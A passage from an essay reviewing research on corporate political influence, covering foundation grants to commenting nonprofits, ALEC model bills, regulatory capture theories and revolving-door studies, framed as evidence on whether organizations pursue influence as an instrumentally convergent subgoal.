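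A regulator has little reason to trust a company's objections to a new rule, because the company might object whatever the facts were. A charity with no obvious stake is more believable, so the company may gain by paying one to comment. For example, when AT&T wanted to merge with T-Mobile, a Louisiana homeless shelter that had received money from AT&T's foundation sent regulators a comment on the merger.

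*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) looked for this pattern in comments to federal agencies. According to Bombardini and Trebbi, a grant from a company's foundation made a nonprofit 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The two comments also tended to use similar language, and a rule was more likely to change in a company's favor when the company's grantees submitted more comments on it.

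The 76 percent is a relative increase. If one nonprofit in a thousand would have commented on a given rule anyway, 1.76 in a thousand would do so after a grant. The nonprofits may also have believed what they wrote. A company can look for groups that already agree with it, and a grant may pay for the staff time to write a comment. The company gains a useful ally either way, but it has altered how the nonprofit pursues its own mission only if the nonprofit changed its position.

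Studies of think tanks face the same difficulty. Justin Farrell's *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016) examined about 40,000 texts from 164 organizations that had cast doubt on climate change. The organizations with corporate funding were more likely to have produced polarizing material, and they emphasized different themes. Some of this difference probably arose because donors chose organizations that already wrote this way.

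A think tank can help a funder by choosing which research to publicize, even if the funder has no influence on the researchers' conclusions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed briefs on the side of Citizens United and later published Fowler and colleagues' summary. Cato's position may help explain why it wanted to publish their result. Sympathy with that position is unlikely to explain the result itself, because Spenkuch, one of Fowler's coauthors, says they had expected to find that donations brought companies significant favors.

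Governments use think tanks too. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that Norway had agreed to pay the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, $5 million, partly to encourage American officials to spend more on foreign aid. Norway's aim was hardly commercial, but an oil company might have used the same method.

Companies sometimes create the groups that speak for them. In the 1990s, Philip Morris had a public relations firm set up the National Smokers Alliance to look like a spontaneous movement of smokers.

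### Model bills

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), founded in 1973, brings state legislators together with companies and conservative groups. Legislators pay small dues, while companies pay thousands of dollars. Members from both sides sit on task forces that draft and vote on model bills. A legislator can fill in the name of her state and introduce a model bill as her own.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared the text of ALEC's model bills with bills in state legislatures to find out which legislators copied them. Conservative and business-friendly legislators were more likely to copy the models, and so were those with little time or staff to write laws themselves. In many states, legislators work part-time and have no policy staff of their own. A finished bill with talking points may be more useful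 to them than a donation.

*USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity made a much wider count in 2019. They used computers to compare model legislation with nearly a million state bills. Over eight years, legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 had become law. One was the Asbestos Transparency Act, which, despite its name, made it harder for people with asbestos-related illnesses to sue companies.

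These figures show how widespread copying is, but not how many of the laws would have passed in different words if nobody had supplied a model. Copying can also be harmless. The Uniform Law Commission has drafted model laws since 1892 so that a contract, for example, means the same thing in Ohio as in Indiana. Business is also not the only source of models. The journalists found bills from liberal groups too, though fewer.

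Companies have also left ALEC when membership became a liability. ALEC had promoted "stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to use deadly force in self-defense. After the shooting of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager, in Florida in 2012, activists publicized the connection, and Coca-Cola and Kraft were among the companies that quit. Neither company had much to gain from a gun law. Their departure fits Bostrom's cautious version of the thesis, under which an organization seeks influence while doing so has few drawbacks and gives some up when the drawbacks grow.

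### Whose preferences predict policy

If these methods work, policy should tend to match the wishes of those who can afford them. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 policy questions that pollsters asked between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among Americans with middle incomes and among those at the 90th income percentile, and counted the powerful interest groups for and against. They then checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years.

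Gilens and Page found that the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy to some extent when taken separately. When they put all three in the same model, the preferences of affluent people and interest groups still mattered, but those of middle-income people had almost no effect. Business groups appeared to have nearly twice as much influence as groups with a mass membership, such as unions and AARP.

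But affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Peter Enns pointed out in a 2015 reply that middle-income people therefore get most of what they want even if politicians listen only to the rich. Gilens and Page had acknowledged this but considered it a poor substitute for real influence. Omar Bashir argued that year that Gilens and Page's model was likely to badly understate the influence of the middle, because the two groups' opinions were so closely related. He also found that when the groups strongly disagreed, the middle got its way about as often as the rich.

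A later study of the same data, *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of rich and middle-income people disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53 percent of these and middle-income people on 47 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These criticisms apply mainly to the comparison between rich and middle-income citizens, so they do less to weaken the finding about interest groups. But that finding doesn't show that the groups' efforts caused the outcomes. Opponents of change have an advantage in Congress, so a group that usually defends existing policy will often appear powerful. Politicians may also agree with business groups without any persuasion.

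### One strategy or several habits

Committee assignments are a good test of whether companies coordinate their methods. When a member of Congress joins a committee that matters to a company, the company's PAC tends to give more to that member and its foundation gives more in the district. Teso found that the company's executives also personally donate 11 percent more to the member. If executives donated only out of conviction and foundations only out of charity, committee assignments shouldn't affect their giving.

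Companies seem to coordinate in other ways too. Some use votes in place of donations, as Walmart does in Arkansas, while lobbying and donations tend to go together. Akey found that companies' lobbying on a policy area and their donations to members of the responsible committee rose and fell almost together. *Policy Uncertainty, Political Capital, and Firm Risk-Taking* (Akey and Lewellen, 2017) found that companies more exposed to changes in government policy donated more.

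But much campaign money reflects donors' personal beliefs. When Jon Corzine and Henry Paulson ran Goldman Sachs together in 1998, Corzine gave only to Democrats and Paulson almost only to Republicans, while the bank's PAC split its donations about equally between the parties. Individual donors generally favor one party, and even executives' donations mostly go to candidates their company's PAC doesn't support.

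PACs depend on contributions from individuals, but Fowler and colleagues calculate that no one at a typical company, including the chief executive, would personally benefit enough from the PAC's donations to justify contributing. Some employees may give because their bosses expect it. Executives whose pay depends on profits donate more than those on fixed salaries, which is consistent both with serving the owners' interests and with serving their own.

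Companies therefore appear to deliberately use part of this money to gain influence. But companies share the goal of profit, so organizations with other goals are better evidence of instrumental convergence. When *Citizens United* reached the Supreme Court, the US Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, filed briefs on the same side. They disagree about most labor laws, but both wanted to be free to spend money on elections. The National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union also supported that side.

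Some of these groups exist mainly to change or defend laws, so political influence is very close to their final goal, as it is for revolutionaries. Unions are a better test because their main work is bargaining with employers. They could in principle stay out of politics, but labor law determines how easily they can recruit members and call strikes.

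## Regulatory capture: definitions, theories and tests

Legislators let regulatory agencies make many of the decisions that matter most to companies. These agencies set electricity prices, approve drugs and inspect mines, so influence over them is a plausible convergent subgoal for the companies they regulate. But people use "capture" to describe almost any rule they dislike, so testing this claim requires a narrower definition.

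### What counts as capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulation as captured when an industry persistently steers it toward the industry's interests and away from the public's. The definition covers both the text of laws and how officials apply them, and it requires that the industry intended the change and acted to bring it about.

This excludes much legitimate influence. Suppose an airline's engineers convince a safety agency that a proposed inspection would damage the part it is supposed to protect, and the agency drops the idea. The airline got the outcome it worked for, but passengers are safer too. Agencies depend on companies for this sort of expertise. But a company exaggerating the cost of an inspection would hold the same meetings and file similar documents, so the two cases are hard to tell apart.

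Bad policy isn't necessarily capture either. In the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), the economist Andrei Shleifer discusses how the European Union bought Covid-19 vaccines. The EU gave the job to procurement officials, who thought their task was to get a low price. They got one, but their contracts only required suppliers to make their best efforts, and doses went to higher bidders elsewhere. Shleifer blames the officials' narrow incentives, not the drug companies.

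A policy can also have mixed causes. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires in the United States fell by 43 percent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 percent. Fire crews now race ambulances to medical emergencies. Shleifer thinks this began as a mistake about what saves lives, and that firefighters' unions have since made it impossible to reverse.

Laws that favor an industry from the start are the hardest to classify. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the laws Congress has passed, so that capture means a departure from those laws in the industry's favor. This gives researchers something to measure, but it misses cases where an industry got the law it wanted and the agency enforces it faithfully. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers captured laws, but identifying them requires another standard of the public interest, such as a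 comparison of costs and benefits.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, and weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They call capture "corrosive" when an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. Most complaints about capture in recent decades have been of this kind, while the classic theory is about industries that want more regulation.

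### Stigler's market for rules

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments have a legal power to coerce people that companies lack, and an industry can profit from that power by getting cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitutes (butter producers, for example, would like to suppress margarine), or officially fixed prices.

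A cash subsidy is often less attractive to an industry than it sounds. Stigler estimated that American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 per person, and that the industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, except that new refineries would have claimed a share of it. Stigler hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry, which is close to a claim of instrumental convergence, at least for businesses.

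Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. In a hypothetical country with 10 million households and five salt producers, an import quota would raise the average household's salt bill by $3 and bring each producer an extra $5 million. Households would lose $30 million in total and producers would gain $25 million, leaving the country $5 million poorer. A campaign that costs $1 million and raises the quota's chance of passing by 30 percentage points would be worth $1.5 million to a single producer, which would pay for it even if the other four contributed nothing.

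A household would gain at most $3 from defeating the quota, hardly enough to justify spending an evening learning about it. If every household gave 50 cents, they could spend $5 million on lobbyists. But salt would be just as cheap for a household that didn't contribute, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

Stigler tested the theory on states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where the roads were better, and where trucks competed less with trains because the average rail journey was longer. He also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists. He expected larger and more urban occupations to get licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

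The truck results also have an innocent explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that sparsely populated states would have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger. It is difficult to think of a safety reason for one of Stigler's examples, though. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so didn't compete with the railroad.

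### A regulator with several groups to please

In Stigler's theory one group wins, though he noticed that the winners rarely got everything. For example, the smallest refineries received oil import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) made such compromises central. The regulator in his model seeks as much political support as possible, and can get it from consumers by lowering prices or from producers by raising profits.

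Suppose it costs a phone company $10 a month to serve each customer, and that its number of customers, in thousands, is 30 minus the monthly price in dollars. The company would charge $20, which brings in 10,000 customers and a monthly profit of $100,000. At $19 it would have 11,000 customers and a profit of $99,000. The regulator can therefore save the existing customers $10,000 by cutting the company's profit by only $1,000, and will probably do so.

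If the price starts at $10, where the company makes no profit, the opposite is true. A $1 increase costs each customer little and brings the company $19,000. The regulator settles on a price in between, where one more small cut would gain as much support as it would lose through lower profits. Peltzman concludes that an industry will always get less from a regulator than from a well-run cartel, as long as consumers object at all to higher prices.

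Peltzman expected regulators to favor producers more in depressions and consumers more in good times. He also thought politicians would gain most from regulating industries that were either monopolies or highly competitive, because prices there start furthest from the compromise a regulator would set between producers and consumers. In this theory, an industry still benefits from influence over its regulator, but other groups have influence too.

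### What the agency knows and Congress doesn't

Neither theory explains why the legislators who create an agency let it favor the industry. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, offers an answer in which capture depends on hidden information. Suppose an electric company's costs are either $80 million or $100 million, and only the company knows which. If Congress pays it $100 million to be sure it supplies power, a low-cost company keeps $20 million. Congress sets up an agency to investigate, and the agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low.

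The company would then spend up to $20 million to have the officials say they found nothing. It can't hand over cash, and a favor such as a future job may be worth less to an official than it costs the company. If half the value is lost, Congress can keep officials honest by offering them $10 million for the proof. That is expensive, so Congress may prefer to make the secret less valuable by reimbursing more of the company's actual costs instead of paying a fixed sum. But a company that gets its costs back has little reason to reduce them.

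In this model, the danger of capture makes electricity more expensive even if no official ever accepts a favor. The model also predicts that companies will try hardest to influence regulators when they know important things that outsiders can't check. An industry whose costs are public has less to gain from a friendly agency.

### Airlines, cotton dust and the burden of proof

Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who benefits from it. Carpenter and Moss reject this because nearly every rule benefits someone. They argue that researchers who claim capture should define the public interest in a way that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy shifted away from it. Researchers should also show that the industry acted with the intention of causing the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

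Carpenter and Moss's strongest American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air fares and routes between states. If the public interest is affordable air travel, there is good evidence of harm. Flights between states cost far more per mile than flights within a state, which the board didn't regulate, and between 1938 and 1971 the board allowed no new major airlines. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favor of the companies they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss say that proof of the third element, that the airlines' own actions caused the board's behavior, is still hard to find.

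A much weaker case is the federal limit on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large companies stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had complied with it, presumably because the cost of compliance kept out newcomers. This meets none of the criteria for capture. The limit had a clear public purpose, since cotton dust causes lung disease, and Viscusi's observation doesn't show that policy moved away from that purpose. Nor does it show that the companies did anything to keep the limit. They may have stopped asking for changes because they thought the rule was too hard to change, since the industry had fought it all the way to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981.

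Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, since companies seldom write down that they intend to harm the public. The law professor Sidney Shapiro, who appeared on a panel with Carpenter (The Regulatory Review, *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured*, 2016), would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies propose. That rule may suit a watchdog, but evidence of instrumental convergence requires intent and action, because an industry that benefits by accident hasn't pursued anything. It doesn't require harm to the public, since a company that worked hard to influence its regulator was seeking influence even if the result was a better rule.

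### Lobbying the agencies

Lobbying reports are direct evidence of what companies try to do. *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats* (Lowry and Volkova, 2025) studied the 500 largest listed US companies in each year from 1999 to 2023. It found that 80 percent of the largest companies that lobbied Congress also lobbied executive agencies, and that companies lobbied about six agencies a year on average. These figures probably understate agency lobbying, since companies generally don't have to report contacts with career civil servants.

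Lowry and Volkova distinguish two reasons for this lobbying, exchanging information with an agency and seeking favors from it. Companies lobbied an agency more when it began to issue more rules relevant to their business, which suggests they wanted to exchange information. They also lobbied more when an agency was investigating them, granting them exemptions or awarding them contracts, which suggests they wanted favors. This second pattern was stronger at agencies whose staff often moved to and from private companies.

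The evidence that companies lobby regulators for favors is more convincing than the evidence that they lobby to share information. Lobbying during rulemaking fits both explanations, because a new rule gives a company reason to share what it knows and to press for better terms. But a company under investigation is unlikely to be lobbying mainly to educate officials. Companies that lobbied while under investigation often received more lenient treatment, although those with a good defense may also have been more willing to lobby.

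The Supreme Court provided another test in 2024 when it overturned its *Chevron* ruling, under which judges had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The share prices of companies that had lobbied agencies the year before did worse than those of other companies. This would be surprising if agencies were only a burden to companies, because the decision weakened agencies. Investors may have thought that the lobbying companies' relationships with officials had lost value. They may also have disliked the legal uncertainty, which would matter most to heavily regulated companies, the ones that lobby agencies.

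Companies are also heavily represented at the White House office that reviews draft rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that the center's 2011 study found that 65 percent of participants in the office's meetings with outsiders represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups. The office was more likely to change or delay rules that attracted heavy lobbying. The center favors stronger regulation, and companies probably lobby most on rules that were already likely to be changed or delayed.

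Other groups can influence agencies too. Maraam Dwidar, whom Grossmann interviewed for a Niskanen Center podcast, found that agencies changed their rules in response to interest groups' comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. Bombardini and Trebbi wrote in 2019 that a comprehensive estimate of lobbying's effect on public welfare remained one of the most elusive goals in the field.

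### Deregulation against the incumbents' wishes

Congress deregulated airlines and trucking, which it would not have done if industries controlled their regulators as firmly as Stigler's most quoted sentence implies. Trucking companies had a lot to lose, because licensing limited their competition. By the time Stigler wrote, regulators were receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for licenses to carry freight between states. Yet the number of licensed carriers had fallen from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, while the amount of freight they carried grew greatly.

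In an essay in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls working in 1970 and 1971 on a White House committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railroads. The truckers and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, lobbied hard against the plan. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that most of the 435 members had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts, and that the committee had to drop the plan. This first attempt at reform failed, but Ford made the same reform a top priority when he became president. Within five years, Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list.

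Peltzman attributes Ford's reversal to inflation, which had made falling freight prices politically valuable, and to the billions of dollars the government was losing on a bankrupt railroad it had taken over. Airline deregulation also had supporters in both parties. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on what regulation cost passengers, President Carter pushed for deregulation, and Congress eventually abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board.

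These reforms are good evidence that an industry's hold on its regulator isn't permanent. They are much weaker evidence against Goal Pursuit, because the truckers tried as hard as they could to keep their protection and lost. Railroads and many businesses that shipped freight stood to gain from more competition in 1971, but Peltzman says they didn't actively lobby for it, which is harder to reconcile with Goal Pursuit. He suspects that companies prefer rules they have already learned to deal with.

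### A drug regulator with a reputation to protect

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) poses a different problem for Stigler's theory. A 1938 law let it keep drugs off the market until their makers had shown that they were safe, and a 1962 law also required makers to show that the drugs worked. Meeting these requirements is expensive, which protects established companies from new ones. Carpenter points out that the companies with the most to gain nevertheless fought both laws fiercely.

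Carpenter attributes the FDA's behavior to its concern for its reputation among doctors, scientists, politicians and the public. If officials approve a drug that kills people, everyone may hear about it, but if patients die waiting for a good drug, few people will ever know. Officials therefore have reason to be cautious whatever the industry wants. Shleifer describes the same incentive in the FDA's 2021 pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, after seven cases of blood clots in seven million doses. He expected the pause to cause tens of thousands of extra infections, for which the agency would face no consequences.

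Established companies may still get quicker approvals. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes a report in which associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader portrayed the FDA as the industry's puppet, partly because the agency presumed that nearly all manufacturers could be trusted. Carpenter explains such trust differently. An agency that has reviewed twenty of a company's drugs knows more about that company's work than about a newcomer's, so it can reasonably decide sooner. He showed mathematically that a neutral regulator who learns from experience would favor older companies in this way, and he and his colleagues found that this model fit the FDA's decisions far better than Stigler's did.

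The favorable treatment is thus poor evidence that drug companies captured the agency, though it doesn't rule out that they tried. If Carpenter is right, a company can also gain a regulator's trust through a long record of sound applications, and few people would worry about that kind of influence.

### When influence over a regulator is worth pursuing

Stigler didn't think every industry would want help from a regulator. Nobody could stop people from taking jobs as domestic servants, so campaigning to limit their number would be pointless. Bus companies can't do much about neighbors who share a car, and an official price for used cars would be unworkable because no two are alike. He also thought the cost of politics usually shut out the smallest industries.

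Organized opponents seem to matter as well. In Stigler's figures for 1960, about 40 percent of people in licensed professions worked for an employer, compared with 88 percent in unlicensed ones. Patients are too scattered to resist the licensing of dentists, but a company that employs hundreds of draftsmen has good reason to resist a law that would raise their pay. Similarly, states with many livestock farmers licensed veterinarians later. However, these data only show which occupations succeeded in getting licensed. Draftsmen may have wanted licensing as much as dentists did, and either tried and failed or didn't try because they expected to fail.

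Some organizations other than investor-owned firms also seek influence. The Teamsters defended trucking regulation alongside the companies they bargained against, and Stigler remarked that universities were skilled at obtaining public money. But both cases involve income, for union members or for the universities, so they provide little evidence about organizations whose missions don't depend on a regulator's help.

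Peltzman observes that industries resisted many of the major expansions of regulation in the twentieth century, then took a prominent part in running the system they had opposed. We would expect this if companies wanted influence over a regulator only as a means to other goals. Influence becomes valuable when an agency can raise a company's costs or keep out its competitors, and the company seeks it if the likely gain exceeds the cost. The evidence fits a conditional subgoal better than a general desire for control.

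Some companies that don't lobby may be making a mistake. Egerod argues that a lack of information keeps most listed American companies from lobbying. If so, they haven't carefully judged that influence would cost too much, and more of them might seek it if they knew what it could bring them.

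## The revolving door and regulators who think like the industry

A company that doesn't know how an agency works can hire someone who used to work there. The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the industries or lobbying firms that deal with it. It is common in the United States. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found that more than half of the 12,869 companies it studied had at least one person in a top position who had worked for a federal agency.

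### What an official can offer an employer

Suppose a bank examiner wants to work for a bank that would pay her twice her salary. She might overlook a problem there in the hope of a job offer. She might instead be unusually strict, so that banks notice how well she knows the rules. Or she might do her job as usual and, once hired, earn the higher salary by calling former colleagues who will still talk to her.

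If officials trade leniency for jobs, they should favor their future employers while still in office. If they use strictness to show their skill, those who later leave for the industry should be tougher in office than those who stay. If they sell access, their employers should benefit mainly after the hire, and less once the officials' contacts have left government.

Leniency and access give a company influence, but a bank that hires a strict examiner for her knowledge may just comply with the rules better. Emery and Faccio cite a finding that financial firms became less risky after hiring a former regulator, partly because they managed their risks more actively.

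### Access for sale

Former congressional staff often earn a lot as lobbyists, and they usually say that clients pay for their expertise. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, tested this by following lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist keeps her expertise but loses a contact in the Senate. The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 percent on average as soon as the senator left, and the drop lasted a long time.

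*The Power of K Street*, in which Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen describe an earlier version of the study, estimates that a typical lobbyist lost $177,000 a year when the politician they had worked for left office. Connections to senators were worth more than connections to representatives, and connections to senior politicians more than those to junior ones. Revenue fell suddenly, which suggests that the lost connection caused the drop. If weak lobbyists had simply worked for weak politicians, their revenue should have declined gradually. Lobbyists still kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so clients were evidently paying for other things too, including the lobbyists' remaining contacts.

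In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied which issues lobbyists work on, using the lobbyists' campaign donations as a sign of whom they know. If a legislator moved from a health care committee to a defense committee, lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to lobby on defense. A lobbyist who mainly sold knowledge of health care would have stayed with health care.

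Expertise still had some value. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists of their own party, but specialists were more likely than other lobbyists to have contacts in the other party. Specialists and well-connected lobbyists both earned more than others, though the premium for connections was more consistent. When Congress paid more attention to an issue, specialists in it did not earn more, because lobbyists without that specialty began lobbying on it too.

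Companies also seem to gain when they hire directly from agencies. Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people between 2000 and 2018. After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of getting a contract from that agency in a given year was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. That is an increase of about two percentage points, because the average chance of a contract between a given company and a given agency was low, at 2.75 percent a year. Emery and Faccio found no increase when the person had left the agency more than two years earlier.

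Contracts were already 75 percent more likely in the year before the hire, which is hard to explain by access gained through the hire. Some of these early contracts could have been favors to a future employer. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, went to prison after inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease with Boeing, which later hired her. But a company might also hire an official to help it carry out a contract it has already won. Emery and Faccio could not link the early increase to the officials with the most power to grant favors, and they think companies mostly hire for current knowledge and connections. Their figures also show no significant fall in contracts after former officials left the company, which is surprising if the contracts depended on those officials' personal contacts.

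Taxpayers bore part of the cost. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after hiring a former official, and the resulting price increases were 24 percent larger. This happened mainly with simple contracts, so the companies were probably not just hiring experts for work that was about to become more complicated.

### How officials treat their future employers

The best evidence of leniency toward future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. The office assigns applications within each narrow technical field almost at random, so examiners can't easily choose the strong applications from a firm they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied about a million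 applications and found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

These data alone can't show whether the examiners were trying to win jobs, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann teaches. A firm might hire an examiner because it enjoyed working with them. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for favoritism that a good working relationship wouldn't explain. They found that examiners were also generous to other firms in their eventual employer's ZIP code, where they might have hoped to work. Examiners who later left for law firms favored firms near their old colleges too, and a college's location helped predict where an examiner would take a job.

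The favoritism was also stronger in years when firms were hiring. Firms hired three times as many examiners in strong years such as 2005 as in weak ones such as 2009. Other inventors' patents cited the favored patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker inventions through. These results are good evidence that the prospect of a job influenced the examiners, though this would not have required an explicit deal.

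Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. Thirty-one percent left for private law firms. The toughest results came from lawyers who later joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers whose future employer was at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28 percent more in damages than those whose future employer did a typical amount. They were also more likely to have charged the chief executive and to have referred the case for criminal prosecution.

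On certain measures, results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, which suggests some leniency. The study also covers only cases that the SEC filed, so it would miss any lawyer who did a company the more effective favor of preventing a case. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

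In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied bank regulators using about 34,000 online résumés. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement in their state was intense, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency. They suggest that regulators learn complicated rules at public expense and then sell that knowledge. If so, the danger is that regulators will favor needlessly complicated rules.

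Lucca and colleagues admit that their test is rough. A wave of enforcement could make banks hire more compliance staff, whether or not those hires had been strict regulators. They cite more direct support from research which found that state regulators who rated banks more harshly moved to the private sector at higher rates.

### Why the results differ

How the prospect of a job at a law firm affects a regulator depends on what the firm wants. A firm that applies for patents wants them approved, so a patent examiner who rejects an application annoys a firm she may want to join. An SEC lawyer can impress a firm that defends companies against the SEC by winning cases, because the firm is not the target of those cases and tougher enforcement brings it more clients.

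Oversight also matters. Supervisors at the patent office approve most decisions by junior examiners with little scrutiny, but an SEC case goes to court, where a weak effort would be easier to notice.

The studies also make different comparisons. An examiner might be strict with nineteen banks and lenient with the one she hopes to join. She would look strict if a researcher compared her average record with her colleagues', but comparing her treatment of different banks would reveal the favoritism. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another, and Lucca and colleagues compared states and years.

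Both patterns can exist at once. Emery and Faccio describe a study by Elisabeth Kempf of analysts at Moody's, a private company that rates the safety of bonds. Investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been accurate. But analysts who had been lenient toward a particular bank were also more likely to get a job there.

### Politically connected firms in Italy

Most studies of the revolving door measure a lobbyist's income, a contract or an official's decision. Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023), in *Connecting to Power*, studied how political connections affect a firm as a whole. They combined records of all Italian firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 and counted a firm as connected if it employed a politician. Many local politicians in Italy keep an ordinary job while in office, so such connections are common, especially at large firms.

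Politically connected firms were more likely to survive, and their revenue and workforce grew faster, but their productivity did not. This could be because successful firms attract politicians. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared firms whose politicians' parties had narrowly won a local election with firms whose politicians' parties had narrowly lost. Firms on the winning side differed from those on the losing side in similar ways, so at least part of the advantage probably came from being close to whoever held power.

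The leading firm in a market was much more likely than its competitors to have a politician on its staff, but much less likely to innovate. Akcigit and colleagues explain this with a model in which political connections help a firm get through red tape. A large firm faces more red tape, and it may find it easier to protect its position through connections than by inventing something. Industries with many connected firms were also less dynamic.

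Influence seems to have helped these firms both survive and gain resources, as a convergent subgoal should. But like the American estimates of the returns to lobbying, this evidence is mostly about profit-seeking firms, and it doesn't show that the firms were seeking influence. A firm may hire a councillor for her contacts, but an employee may also run for the council because she cares about the local school.

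### Regulators who come to think like the industry

A regulator can also favor an industry without wanting a job or a favor, because she has come to see the world as the industry does. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on capture, calls this cultural capture. Others call it cognitive capture. Kwak describes three ways it can happen:

- **Identity.** People more readily accept the views of those they consider similar to themselves. A regulator who trained in finance may think of herself as a finance professional and see bankers as colleagues.
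- **Status.** People tend to defer to those they admire. A famous banker's forecast may impress a regulator more than an equally good one from a tenants' group.
- **Relationships.** It is easier to see the point of view of people one meets often, and harder to disappoint them.

These pressures should matter most when the evidence is complicated and a regulator has to decide whom to trust. But a regulator who honestly agrees with the industry would make the same decisions as one swayed by these pressures, and the industry is sometimes right.

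One way to distinguish the two would be to give regulators the same analysis, signed by a bank in some cases and by a consumer group in others. If the evidence persuaded them, the signature should make little difference. Another would be to randomly assign some regulators to work inside the companies they oversee, and check whether their decisions changed without any new evidence. Later results can also help, because if regulators had good reasons for trusting an industry, the products they approved should turn out as well as others. The favored patents turned out worse.

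The available evidence on cognitive capture is less direct. An essay on ProMarket examined the careers of SEC enforcement lawyers. SEC leaders often describe private lawsuits by shareholders as an essential supplement to the agency's work. Yet none of the lawyers the essayist identified as working in enforcement in 2015 left to bring such suits, and only five of those working there in 2019 had brought them before joining the agency. The essayist suggests cultural capture may be the reason, but pay or the hiring habits of shareholders' law firms might also explain the pattern. The lawyers' careers also don't show how they decided cases.

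Some findings count against an effect of identity. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the results of SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those of other lawyers, though they had information on prior jobs for only part of their sample. Emery and Faccio review older research on the Federal Communications Commission, which is divided. One study found that having people from broadcasting at the commission made decisions favorable to broadcasters more likely, while a later one found that commissioners' industry background explained little about their votes. A shared outlook also doesn't explain the patent results well, since examiners were less generous to future employers when those firms weren't hiring.

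### Rules that make officials wait

Many governments restrict what officials may do just after they leave office. IDA, an American research institute, explains that former executive branch staff may not represent others before their old agency on matters they worked on. Senior officials may not represent anyone before that agency at all for one to two years.

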